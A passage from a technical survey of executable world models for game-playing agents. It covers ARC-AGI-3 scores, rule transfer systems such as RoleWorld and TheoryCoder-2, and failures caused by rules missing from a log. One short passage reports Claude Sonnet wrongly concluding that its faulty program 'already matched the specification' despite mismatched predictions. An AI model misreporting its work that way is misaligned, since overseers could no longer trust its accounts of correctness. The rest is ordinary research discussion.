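Tycho, Twin and the agent in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* also combine executable models, feedback and planning on these games. The last of these plans inside its program before it acts in a game, and scored 58.1% with GPT-5.5 and 41.3% with GPT-5.4.

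### Public games and hidden games

None of Schema's scores come from ARC-AGI-3's hidden games, which ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, doesn't release for general academic use. Memorisation is unlikely to explain its results on the public games, because the models it used there have stated training-data cutoffs before the games' release in March 2026. It is more plausible that the design is fitted to the 25 public games, since developers can watch them while designing prompts and tools. The public games may also be easier. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the semi-private set, the hidden games that ARC Prize uses for its own tests. Schema's results on DiG-bench and MazeBench make it less likely that the design suits only the public games, but a test on hidden games would be better evidence.

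Selecting results can also raise a public score. In July 2026, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported 98.98% for an earlier version in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They had used the stronger Fable 5 to rerun every game on which Opus 4.8 scored below 80, and kept the better result. The later 99.2% comes from Fable 5 alone.

Frontier models have since nearly solved the hidden games without a harness like Schema. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported semi-private scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

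The result depends heavily on what information the model can retain. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The *provider adapter* also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of these two features on GPT-5.6. The table adds later scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and from ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* gives 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the setup, so listing it as an adapter score is an inference.

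| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

So a strong enough model doesn't need a maintained program even for the hidden games, though it may still build some kind of symbolic model. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra recorded objects, coordinates and rules in its notes using its own compact notation, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west". When it could also run code, it wrote solvers for each game and a script that compared its predictions with what happened.

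Smaller models that run offline still do worse. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, and that the grand prize remains unclaimed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics processor. Its agent tests rules with short batches of actions and keeps files of confirmed and rejected rules.

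Even the hidden games test only some of what a world model needs. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) argues that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't directly test whether an agent can keep track of a changing world that it sees only in part. The games also have fixed goals and are deterministic, so stopping at the first wrong prediction, as Schema does, works well in them. In a world where goblins sometimes miss, stopping this way would interrupt a good plan after almost every miss, and might lead the agent to revise a correct rule.

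## Reusing learned rules in new levels and worlds

An agent that has learned a rule in one level can try it in the next without relearning it. Whether the rule still works depends on what has changed and on whether the model stores the changed part separately from the rest.

| What is new | What stays the same | What the model has to store separately |
|---|---|---|
| The layout | The objects and the rules | Where things are |
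| The objects | The rules | Which object behaves in which way |
| The details, such as amounts or action sequences | The general pattern | The numbers and the low-level actions |

Lifted rules usually work in a new layout, as the lava rules of Crespo-Fernández and colleagues did on a larger grid and the ice rule did in a new MazeBench room. But an agent can store a detail of one level as if it were a general rule. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a game in which the horizontal controls reverse between levels 4 and 5, and again before level 6. All three runs with Claude Opus 5 carried the old direction into level 5. Two runs then made the direction an input that the agent has to supply on each level. The third only corrected the stored value, which was wrong again on level 6. A history check on level 4 couldn't have caught the mistake, because the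 stored direction was correct on that level.

*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can reuse a learned rule by changing the visible game in every episode while keeping the underlying rule the same. With Opus 5 in Claude Code, scores rose almost as fast when the game changed as when it repeated (learning slopes of 3.77 and 4.30). Agents using Sonnet 5 or Gemini Flash models improved much more slowly when the game changed. The agents misled by past success were those that remembered what had worked but not why.

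### Schema Networks and altered Breakout

*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) was an early demonstration that learned rules could work in new layouts without further training. The word "schema" comes from Drescher, and the method is unrelated to Schema, the 2026 agent by Zeng and colleagues.

A Schema Network describes a game as a list of entities with on-off attributes, such as colour, shape and position. Each schema is a template that predicts that one attribute will be on at the next step if certain attributes of the entity and its neighbours are on now. Some schemas also require an action. A schema might predict, for example, that a ball will bounce upwards if a piece of the paddle is directly below it. This works anywhere on the screen because the template refers to neighbours instead of fixed places. Several schemas can predict the same attribute, and any one of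 them is enough, so the model can represent alternative causes. An entity stays where it is unless a schema predicts that it will move.

The learner adds one schema at a time. Each new schema has to explain some outcomes that the existing ones don't, without predicting any outcome that didn't happen. The learner then removes any conditions the schema doesn't need. To plan, the system picks a reward that looks reachable and works backwards through the schemas to find actions that lead to it. Like the metarule learner, this method can't handle random outcomes, such as goblins that sometimes miss.

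Kansky and colleagues tried the method on Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. They trained the method on a small version and tested it on altered versions. They trained A3C, a deep reinforcement-learning method, on the standard version.

| Altered game | A3C, with object information | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 11.1 | 41.4 |
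| Wall in the middle | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| One group of bricks that moves when hit | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The A3C scores are averages of its best two out of five training attempts, which favours it. But A3C learns a policy, and 200,000 frames is little training for that kind of method. The table is better evidence that a model with a planner transfers well than that schemas are the best kind of model.

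Another test checked whether the model had found the cause of a reward. During training, the bricks were in random positions, and six colours gave a point while two took one away. In the test, all the bricks that gave points were on one side. The Schema Network aimed for that side and scored 5.8 on average, while A3C with object information showed no preference and averaged 1.6. Scores varied widely between episodes.

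The brick colours were the same in training and testing, so this didn't test new objects. Pruthi, González and colleagues (2020), in *Structure Mapping for Transferability of Causal Models*, proposed a way to handle new objects. Suppose green boxes are keys and red boxes are locks, and a new level swaps the colours. The agent touches a red box, expecting a penalty for trying a lock too early, but the box disappears as a key would. The learner then searches the old world's objects for one whose rule predicts this result, and classifies the red box as a key. Pruthi and colleagues tested the model of the first world but had not yet evaluated this mapping.

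### TheoryCoder and TheoryCoder-2

When the details change more than this, an agent may still be able to reuse a general pattern, such as "get the key, then unlock the door". TheoryCoder, built by Ahmed and colleagues in 2025, keeps such patterns separate from the code that models each game. People wrote the patterns as abstract STRIPS-style operators, and GPT-4o wrote the low-level code in Python. The code transferred well by itself. After learning one version of the puzzle game Baba Is You, TheoryCoder solved all 40 levels of a different-looking version without revising its program. The operators mainly made planning faster. On one Sokoban level, planning one box at a time cut the search from 150 seconds to 0.4 seconds.

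Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, had GPT-4o write the operators too. One of the hand-written operators that they used for comparison, which the learned ones resembled, says in simplified form:

```
unlock(door, key)
    requires: holding(key), key fits door, door is locked
    effect:   door is unlocked
```

Their system, TheoryCoder-2, works as follows:

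1. GPT-4o reads the initial state, a description of the game and a few toy examples, and writes the operators.
2. The agent takes some random actions. GPT-4o then writes a Python transition function, and a Python test for each predicate, such as whether the agent is holding a key.
3. A classical planner finds a sequence of operators that reaches the goal.
4. For each operator, a second planner searches inside the Python model for basic moves that make the operator's effects true.
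5. If the plan fails, GPT-4o compares the predicted and real transitions and repairs the Python code. If there is no mismatch to repair, the agent tries other operators to look for one.

The system keeps its operators and code for the next level, and adds to them only if necessary. The table shows how many tokens each agent used on some of the 13 tasks. BabyAI is a grid game with keys and coloured doors.

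| Task | TheoryCoder-2 | TheoryCoder-2, starting afresh each time | WorldCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 7,171 | 8,441 | 19,684 |
| BabyAI, pick up a key | 8,588 | 8,588 | 18,013 |
| BabyAI, unlock a door | 33,116 | 33,116 | 97,938 |
| BabyAI, first combined level | 1,961 | 44,725 | 119,330 |
| MiniHack, 5 by 5 room | 5,163 | 5,163 | 8,144 |
| MiniHack, 15 by 15 room | 0 | 4,837 | 0 |
| MiniHack, kill a minotaur with a wand | 19,433 | 19,433 | 62,165 |
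| All 13 tasks | 121,529 | 268,241 | 437,719 |

Every agent solved Sokoban and the two simple BabyAI tasks. Only TheoryCoder-2 solved two of the three combined BabyAI levels, and no agent solved the third. WorldCoder also failed the minotaur task. Reuse more than halved the number of tokens, but Ahmed and colleagues report that it didn't raise the success rate, since the version that started afresh could solve the same tasks. That version discarded both the operators and the Python code, so we can't tell whether reusing the operators or the code saved more tokens. In MiniHack's larger room, WorldCoder needed no new tokens either, although it has no operators.

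The system also relied on knowledge it did not learn from experience. GPT-4o proposed the initial operators before the agent had acted. The description of the minotaur task gave the wand's range and the order of the actions needed to fire it. Ahmed and colleagues expect that less familiar games will need operators learned by trial and error. The Python tests were fragile too. When the state listed open and closed doors under different names, GPT-4o wrote tests that wrongly assumed open doors would vanish from the state. Listing each door as one object with properties for "closed" and "locked" fixed this.

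### RoleWorld: roles, parameters and states

RoleWorld, by Xiao and colleagues, stores an object's behaviour separately from its identity. A *role* describes a function that many objects could have, such as supplying a resource. Each role has *parameters*, which stay fixed for a given object within one world, and *state variables*, which can change at every step. For a tree, the parameters might be the resource it yields (wood) and the tool it requires (none). A plant's ripeness could be a state variable. An object can have several compatible roles.

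The transition rules refer only to roles. Each rule gives a triggering event, the roles of the participants, the conditions and the effects. "Harvesting a resource supplier with the required tool adds its yield to the inventory" can therefore apply to trees, stones or any other object with that role. A strong language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, writes the roles and rules in an ordinary world, where it can restore states and run controlled tests. In a new world, the rules stay fixed and the agent revises only each object's roles and parameters.

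The agent assigns roles by comparing predicted effects with observed ones. If $H$ is a combination of roles and parameters for the objects involved, its probability after step $t$ is

$$P_t(H) \propto P_{t-1}(H)\,\mathcal{L}_t(H)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_t(H)$ is the probability that $H$ gave to exactly the effects that occurred. Suppose the agent meets an unknown plant and considers three equally likely hypotheses: it never stings, always stings, or stings half the time. After one sting, their probabilities are 0, 2/3 and 1/3. If every hypothesis gave the result a probability of zero, the agent has to propose new ones. A result of the expected kind but the wrong amount suggests a wrong parameter, while a different kind of result may mean a wrong role. For example, if a stone yields nothing to bare hands but yields something to a pickaxe, it is probably a resource supplier that requires a tool.

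Xiao and colleagues tested RoleWorld on seven altered versions of Mars. The table shows average rewards with two language models choosing the actions. The Induction from Reflection method writes rules in English from past runs.

| Method | Earlier learning | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction from Reflection | Five episodes in each altered world | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| WALL-E | Five episodes in each altered world | 1.5 | 5.4 |
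| PoE-World | Five episodes in each altered world | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| WorldCoder | Up to five episodes in the ordinary world | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| RoleWorld | Up to five episodes in the ordinary world | 6.5 | 8.1 |

RoleWorld's comparison with WorldCoder is the fairest, since both used GPT-5.6 Sol in the ordinary world. The three methods that learned in the altered worlds had to use the weaker model from the table for everything, which probably explains part of RoleWorld's lead with Qwen3-8B.

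Changing roles helped most when the designers had changed what each task depends on. With Qwen3-8B, RoleWorld scored 0.9 in that world when it couldn't adapt, 1.4 when it could change only parameters, and 6.8 when it could also change roles. When only the terrain changed, adaptation didn't help (9.4 with it, 9.7 without). Across all seven worlds, removing the prompts for testing uncertain roles lowered RoleWorld's average to 3.6, below the 4.9 it scored without adaptation.

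Roles were also easier to correct than parameters. In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues made the role wrong in 27 of 30 object-role pairs, and the agent corrected every role within 100 deliberate tests. When they instead made 90% of the parameters wrong, only about 65% were right after 300 tests. A wrong role tends to predict a visibly different kind of result, while the effect of a wrong parameter may show up only under particular conditions.

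RoleWorld did poorly when the terrain, survival rules and task dependencies all changed together, earning 3.0 and 3.3 with the two models. Bad decisions explain much of the shortfall, since a hand-written planner using the same roles and rules raised the seven-world average from 6.5 to 12.2. More fundamentally, an agent can't add a role or a rule in the new world, so it can't represent a new kind of behaviour. The results show that RoleWorld can reassign familiar objects, but Mars keeps the original game's objects and so doesn't test it on unfamiliar ones.

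### Carrying "hot things damage" to a world with steam

Suppose the agent from the six-step log has learned that hot things damage it, and enters a world where the only hot thing is steam. In RoleWorld's terms, the rule might be

```
when the agent enters a cell containing a burner:
    health falls by burner.damage
```

Fire and lava are burners with a damage of 10. If the new log lists steam as hot, and the agent treats hot things as burners, it can predict that it will lose 10 health before touching any steam. If touching it removes only 4, the agent changes the damage for steam and keeps the rule. If the steam comes from a vent that opens and closes, the rule also needs a state variable for whether the vent is open.

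If the log doesn't list steam as hot, the agent has to recognise it by its behaviour. The rule can't prevent the first burn, but after that the agent can predict the effect of every other patch of steam.

Suppose the log gives temperatures instead of the word "hot". Coins are at 20 degrees, fire at 800 and lava at 1,100. Any threshold from 20 to 800 degrees fits the six steps. In the new world, steam at 100 degrees is harmful and a warm stone at 40 degrees is harmless.

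| Rule | Steam | Warm stone |
|---|---|---|
| Things above 30 degrees damage | Harmful | Harmful (wrong) |
| Things above 60 degrees damage | Harmful | Harmless |
| Things above 500 degrees damage | Harmless (wrong) | Harmless |
| Fire and lava damage | Harmless (wrong) | Harmless |

The 30-degree rule is too broad, and the last two are too narrow. A narrow rule fails as soon as the agent walks into the steam, but the 30-degree rule could persist because the agent never tests it, as with the red rule and the carpet. If the stone lay across the only path to the exit, WorldCoder's optimism requirement would force a revision, because no plan in the model would lead to a reward.

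An operator can also be too broad because it lacks a condition. TheoryCoder's operator for pushing a Sokoban box into a hole at first allowed plans that put one box in a hole but jammed another in a corner. Ahmed and colleagues had to add "no box is stuck" to its effects by hand. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes an agent in ScienceWorld, a text game of simple experiments, whose memory included advice to use a lighter, fire or oven to change a substance's state. This advice could lead the agent to heat something it should freeze.

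Detailed memories hurt performance when an agent applies them too loosely. *STRATA* (2026) reports that, in ScienceWorld, one memory system retrieved a procedure for a goal that looked similar to the current one but was its opposite. The agent followed the procedure exactly and scored −100 with one language model and −80 with another, on a task that an agent without memory solved. Adding links that mark opposite goals raised STRATA's own ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to as much as 96.7.

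### Keeping a growing rule library usable

A library of rules grows with each new world, and a larger library can make learning harder. *Forgetting to learn logic programs* (2019) found that learners that kept everything accumulated too much background knowledge, and that forgetting some of it could substantially improve learning. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found the opposite for coding agents, whose average performance rose as their pool of memories grew. The difference is probably that a logic learner has to search through combinations of all its background knowledge, while a coding agent reads only the few memories it retrieves. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, points out that retrieval can also get worse when a library is large and unorganised.

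**Pruning.** The agent in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) can delete skills that it hasn't used for a long time. This is risky for a world model, because a rule about a rare hazard may go unused for thousands of steps and still be right. WALL-E 2.0, by Zhou and colleagues, instead evaluates a rule by the errors it corrects. *Self-Evolving Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Tool-Augmented Spatial Reasoning* (2026) deletes entries with a high error rate, but only after a minimum number of uses, so that it doesn't delete a good entry because of a few unlucky results. It then repairs or discards whatever depended on the deleted entry. For example, an agent that deleted its definition of "hot" would need to repair or discard its rule about burns.

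The autoresearch agent merges two skills if their text similarity score is at least 0.8. "Fire hurts with a shield" and "fire hurts without a shield" might well be merged under this test, though they make different predictions. RoleWorld merges rules only if they share the same trigger, participants and structure of conditions and effects. Constants that differ become parameters, so "fire subtracts 10" and "steam subtracts 4" become one rule with two values. The system then checks that the merged rule gives the same predictions on the recorded cases. *Knowledge Refactoring for Inductive Program Synthesis* (2020) restructures a whole logic program to remove repetition, inventing predicates where they help, without changing what the program means.

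Failing to retrieve a relevant rule is worse for a world model than for a library of advice. Under the *STRIPS* convention, a model that fails to retrieve its rule about steam will predict that steam is harmless, with no sign that a rule is missing. If the rules are code, the safest approach is to check every rule for the current action, which usually takes little compute. Retrieval by similarity is necessary only when a language model has to read the rules.

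*SkillOps* (2026) found that maintaining a skill library helped agents that simply retrieve skills, made little difference to agents that plan with a language model, and could conflict with agents that repair their own skills. Its test library was half synthetic.

Some agents hardly use their libraries. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) found that two systems reported to benefit from learned tools never directly reused them. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that on MC-EvoBench, a Minecraft benchmark, there was no stable benefit from carrying what an agent had learned into a reset world. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) argues that researchers should give the baseline the same computing budget and examine how the system actually behaves. TheoryCoder-2's results in the larger MiniHack room are convincing evidence of reuse,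 because the agent used no new tokens there and so must have relied on what it had already learned.

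## Failures when the log lacks a rule that matters

A model can pass every history check and still fail when the agent meets a situation that the log doesn't cover. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a learner used to build and check a model and those an agent meets when using it.

Suppose the agent from the six-step log enters a cave with a blue flame, which is hot but not red, and finds a pair of fireproof boots. It never wore such boots during the six steps, so the log contains no evidence about whether they matter. All three rules below explain the losses at steps 3 and 4.

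| Rule | Blue flame, no boots | Lava, with boots |
|---|---|---|
| Red things hurt | Harmless (wrong) | Harmful (wrong) |
| Hot things hurt | Harmful | Harmful (wrong) |
| Hot things hurt unless the agent wears fireproof boots | Harmful | Harmless |

Any score based only on a program's predictions for the logged steps is the same for all three rules. If a learner prefers one of them, the preference must come from something else, such as a penalty for long rules or a hint in its instructions.

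The opposite mistake about the boots is more dangerous. If the agent had worn them throughout the log, a model with no condition for boots would treat fire as safe even without them, as in the earlier example of the unrecorded shield. SAM, Juba and colleagues' cautious learner, would keep "boots on" as a precondition if its vocabulary included boots.

Blue flames are a change in the environment, but an agent can also cause a shift when the environment stays the same. Many logs record random moves, while a planner searches for situations that random moves rarely reach.

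### One missing rule in a chess-like game

Javier Aguilar Martín measured the damage from such a gap in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*. The test game is a relative of chess on a 5 by 5 board, in which a player wins by capturing the enemy general. Aguilar Martín added one rule: if both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. Random games seldom last that long, and the rule decided only 76 of 3,000 of them, or 2.5%. Competent players reach move 100 much more often. (The paper puts the share of their games that the rule decides at about half. That seems too high, since its own counts have only 28% to 43% of such games reaching the limit.)

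The history check tests a program on about 40 random games, and the program passes if it predicts every transition correctly. A program without the extra rule can still pass. It is also right about at least 98% of the states its planner visits, because less than 1% of those states are positions at move 100 with unequal pieces.

To isolate the effect of the missing rule, Aguilar Martín wrote a program by hand with every rule except this one. A planner using it played 2,400 games against the same planner with the true rules and won 40.4%, counting a draw as half a win. When both sides had the true rules, the figure was 49.5%. The difference of 9.1 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 6.5 to 11.7. The planner probably does worse because it aims for what it expects to be a draw when it is behind on pieces.

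This doesn't show that a learner would ever produce such a program, so Aguilar Martín repeated the test with programs that GPT-5.4 mini wrote from the incomplete rules and a log of random games. Of 20 programs, 9 passed the check, and all 9 played worse, winning 34.5% of games on average. None of their logs contained a game that the missing rule decided. Ten other logs did, and none of the programs written from them passed. The remaining program failed because of an unrelated error. With the complete rules, all 20 programs passed and won 47.1% of games. The win rate of the nine incomplete programs fell by 15.4 points, compared with 9.1 for the hand-written one, probably because the generated code had other small faults.

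Most small games don't have this problem. In tic-tac-toe, a program that passed the check was right about all 16,167 possible transitions. Aguilar Martín also tried six other unusual rules, five of them for Connect Four, but none was both rarely triggered in random play and highly influential in competent play. In Connect Four, random players also reached by chance whatever a good player could force.

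### The chance of missing a rule

If a random game triggers a rule with probability $r$, it misses the rule with probability $1-r$. A log of $N$ independent games misses it with probability $(1-r)^N$. If a program without the rule loses $c$ in win rate, then

$$\text{expected harm} = c\,(1-r)^N$$

With $r = 0.0253$ and $N = 40$, the chance of missing the rule is about 0.36. With $c = 0.091$, the expected harm is about 3.3 percentage points. The log would need 117 games to bring the chance of a miss below 5%. A complicated game may have many rare rules. If there were ten, each as rare as this one and independent of the others, a log of 40 games would miss at least one about 99% of the time.

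Aguilar Martín varied $r$ by changing the move limit. The table shows the calculated harm for a log of 40 games, with the loss rounded to 12 points.

| Move limit | Random games the rule decides | Chance that the log misses it | Expected harm, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33.7% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| 60 | 10.7% | 1.1% | 0.1 |
| 80 | 5.6% | 10.0% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 35.8% | 4.3 |
| 140 | 0.7% | 76.5% | 9.2 |

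Using the same cost for every row is a reasonable approximation here because competent players reached the move limit in 18% to 28% of games at limits of 30, 60 and 100 moves, while the share for random players fell from 44% to 7% as the limit rose.

The performance lost to a missing rule also has an upper bound, which is the chance that the planner queries the program during a game about a situation the program gets wrong. If the planner never does this, it plays exactly as it would with the true rules.

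A perfect result on the check is only a weak guarantee. If a finished program passes $N$ new games, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about $3/N$ of such games would expose an error. For 40 games that is 7.5%, so the program could easily still lack a rule that matters in 2.5% of games.

### Examples didn't teach the rule

The formula assumes that a learner writes the rule whenever the log contains it, but the language models in Aguilar Martín's tests never wrote it. The table shows some attempts to repair programs written from the incomplete rules.

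| Added information | Model | Accuracy on the check | Rule learned | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5.4 mini | 100% | No | 28% |
| 54 examples from real games | GPT-5.4 | 95.9% | No | 42% |
| 120 examples from constructed positions | GPT-5.4 | 0.4% | No | 5% |
| The missing rule in words, and 120 examples | GPT-5.4 mini | 100% | Yes | 53% |

Each win rate comes from one program and 40 games, so only the large differences mean much. The constructed positions couldn't occur in real play, and trying to fit them ruined parts of the program that had been correct.

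In a larger test, the two models wrote 120 programs from logs of 40, 120 or 200 games, with new games at every revision. All the programs lacked the rule, although a log of 200 games has less than a 1% chance of containing no example of it.

Aguilar Martín then found a flaw in this test. The error messages never showed the correct result, so they gave the models almost no information about what the rule did. After a fix, the messages showed both the predicted and correct results, but all 12 new programs still lacked the rule. In nine of them, the model had repaired everything else.

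A few trials with other models had the same outcome. Qwen3-Coder-30B missed the rule in all three trials, and Claude Sonnet missed it in two. In one of those two, Claude Sonnet examined the wrong predictions and concluded that its draw at the move limit "already matched the specification". Aguilar Martín concludes that the models were translating the written rules rather than inferring new ones.

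### Checking the program on competent play

Games between competent players expose the error. When Aguilar Martín added some of these games to the check, the incomplete program's accuracy fell from 100% to 99.96%. The program would therefore fail a check that requires 100% accuracy, but it would still pass one with a threshold of 99%.

A second example, the game Beacon, shows how much one well-chosen game can add to a log. Each player has a hidden type, 0 or 1. For eight turns each, players must make the move that is safe for their own type or lose at once. The survivors then guess each other's type, which they can work out from the earlier moves. Competent players always reach the guess, but random players reach it about once in 65,536 games. Aguilar Martín wrote a program that infers the opponent's type correctly until the guess, then reverses it. The program made no errors in 8,156 checks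 from 2,000 random games, yet it lost all 1,200 games against a player with the true rules. When one competent game replaced one of the 2,000 random ones, the program made four errors and failed the check.

This remedy requires someone who already has the true rules to supply the competent game. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has only its own play. It can compare its predictions with the results, but if its model is faulty, it may avoid the situations that would expose the fault. An exhaustive search of Beacon also takes little computation, because every unsafe move ends the game. A search that started with the deepest positions found the error after 17 states. In most games, the number of positions grows far too fast for an exhaustive search.

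### Code that extrapolates

However, a rule learned from a narrow log sometimes works far outside it. If a fire reduces health by 10, the line `health - 10` is correct whether the agent has 40 health or 4,000.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated software project with a backlog, technical debt and bugs. The company Quome led the study, which promotes Quome's software framework. One of the project's rules adds a quarter of the debt, rounded down, to the number of bugs. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, saw 1,000 transitions from random actions and wrote a program to explain them. A neural network and a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the result of the most similar recorded case, learned from the same transitions. The table gives the share of test transitions that each method predicted exactly.

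| Method | Familiar values | Values ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Code from the written rules | 100% | 100% |
| Code from transitions | 43% | 43% |
| Neural network | 40% | 0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 17% | 0% |

The code was wrong more than half the time on both familiar and large values, though it was no worse on the large ones. Code applies the rule it contains to new values even when that rule is wrong. Requiring exact answers also puts a neural network at a disadvantage, because near misses count as errors.

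Code that fits the range of values in the log can still be wrong outside it. Suppose one rule adds bugs equal to the debt divided by 4, rounded down, and another divides by 5 instead. If the debt never exceeds 3 in the log, both rules always add zero bugs. At a debt of 40, the first adds 10 and the second adds 8. A cap on the number of bugs would also be undetectable if the project never reached it.

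Accurate predictions along familiar paths are poor evidence that a learner has found the rules. With 10,000 transitions, the nearest-neighbour method predicted all eight random test runs of 20 steps without an error, yet it got only 30% of the transitions right on a test designed to exercise every rule. In *stable-worldmodel*, a testing platform for neural world models, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) similarly note that the training data may contain no collisions or changes in friction, so a neural model can score well on standard tests and still get the physics wrong.

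Larger models didn't help Schwoebel and colleagues. A 30-billion-parameter coding model scored 33% and a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 43%. They conclude that random actions don't produce the data needed to identify the rule. Missing data can't be the whole explanation, because the 30-billion-parameter model's programs reproduced only about 90% of the transitions they had been shown. If it were, a capable learner would fit the log perfectly and make mistakes only on transitions outside it. None of these models is close to the current frontier, either.

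Another experiment in the same paper is better evidence that data matters. A simple algorithm started with 108 candidate rules, including the true one, and eliminated those that made a wrong prediction. When it chose actions to tell the remaining candidates apart, it found the true rule in 11.2 steps on average. With random actions it took 14.7 steps, and for two of the five hidden rules it never finished. Those two rules have an effect only when debt is high, and random actions rarely let debt build up. Most learners don't start with a short list that contains the right answer, so these results probably overstate how quickly an agent could succeed.

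### Model, data or task?

Agents using Zeng and colleagues' Schema found many hidden rules by choosing their own experiments, while Aguilar Martín's models couldn't learn one rule from dozens of examples. Three differences might explain this.

Schema's best results come from stronger models, but GPT-5.4, the larger model in Aguilar Martín's tests, also inferred some hidden rules when Rodionov's agents used it on ARC-AGI-3.

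The check passed incomplete programs because the data came from random games, but this doesn't explain why the models still failed when the log contained the rule and the error messages described its effect.

An agent in Schema receives no rules, so it has to rely on what it observes. Aguilar Martín's models received a description that looked complete, and Claude Sonnet's comment suggests that they gave it more weight than the evidence. They also saw only the first 30 transitions and some error messages, and couldn't investigate the log or try a move.

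The task most likely explains the failure to learn, although removing the misleading text isn't enough by itself. When Aguilar Martín withheld all the rules of the chess-like game, none of five programs passed the check. A direct test would be to give an agent like Schema's the same incomplete rules and let it play.

Choosing actions doesn't guarantee that a log covers everything either, as the mistake about single-use refuelling stations in Schema's tests showed.

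Fitting the log more closely doesn't always improve play, even for agents that choose their own actions. Lehmann and colleagues compared ways of maintaining a program on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games with Claude Opus 4.8. Automatic repair after every failed check produced programs that matched the recorded transitions much better, but it scored 83.07, while letting the agent decide when to request a repair scored 88.49. An accurate program may still lack the goal of the game, or describe details that don't affect the next move. Each method had one run, so the difference could be luck. With four newer models, every method averaged at least 98.68.

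### Why broad robustness requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent can cope with a wide enough range of shifts only if it has learned the causes in its environment. They treat a shift as an *intervention*, an outside change to some variable, such as painting every hot object blue. An agent's *regret* is the utility it loses compared with the best possible decision. If an agent has zero regret under every such intervention, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct a complete causal model of everything that affects its utility. If its regret is small, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and may miss weak causal links.

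The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent bets on whether an unseen object will burn anyone who touches it, and wins 1 for a correct bet. Somebody has painted all the objects red. Let $p$ be the chance that an object burns after this change. Now add another change: with probability $q$, the object burns regardless of its properties. The overall chance of a burn is

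$$q + (1-q)\,p$$

The best bet changes from "harmless" to "harmful" when this probability reaches one half. If the agent switches at $q = 0.4$, then $p = (0.5-0.4)/(1-0.4)$, or 1/6. The switching point therefore shows what the agent expects after the painting. Repeating this with many combinations of changes recovers the whole model.

The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The agent performs well under all changes to single variables and all random mixtures of them.
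- It knows which change has occurred. (Not knowing would make its task harder, so it would need at least as much causal knowledge.)
- Its decision doesn't affect the environment. This excludes most of the agents discussed so far, though Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended to them.
- The best decision depends on the environment, and the environment isn't one of a few finely balanced exceptions.

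Real agents face far fewer shifts, so they may need less causal knowledge. But the theorem still implies that if the log fits two causal models equally well, no learning method can guarantee good decisions under all the shifts where the models disagree. Writing the model as explicit rules doesn't remove this limit, as the red rule shows by failing on a blue flame.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that pursues new goals in an environment that stays the same. They show that if the agent can achieve a wide range of goals with up to $n$ successive sub-goals, its choices determine an approximate model of the environment. If $P$ is the true probability of some result of an action and $\hat{P}$ is the value recovered from the agent's choices, then

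$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $\delta$ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to an optimal agent. For $\delta = 0$ and $n = 51$, the error is at most 0.1 when $P = 0.5$. When $P = 0.01$, it can be as large as 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about unlikely results. (The missing rule in the chess-like game is a different case, since its effect is certain but the situation is rare.) An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model.

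This theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state, that the environment's rules never change and that every state can be reached from every other. The model may also be only implicit in the agent's choices, so the agent need not contain anything like a readable program.

Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one. In a world where everything hot is red, an agent can plan a route to any goal without knowing whether heat or redness causes burns. It needs to know only when it meets something hot that isn't red, such as a blue flame.

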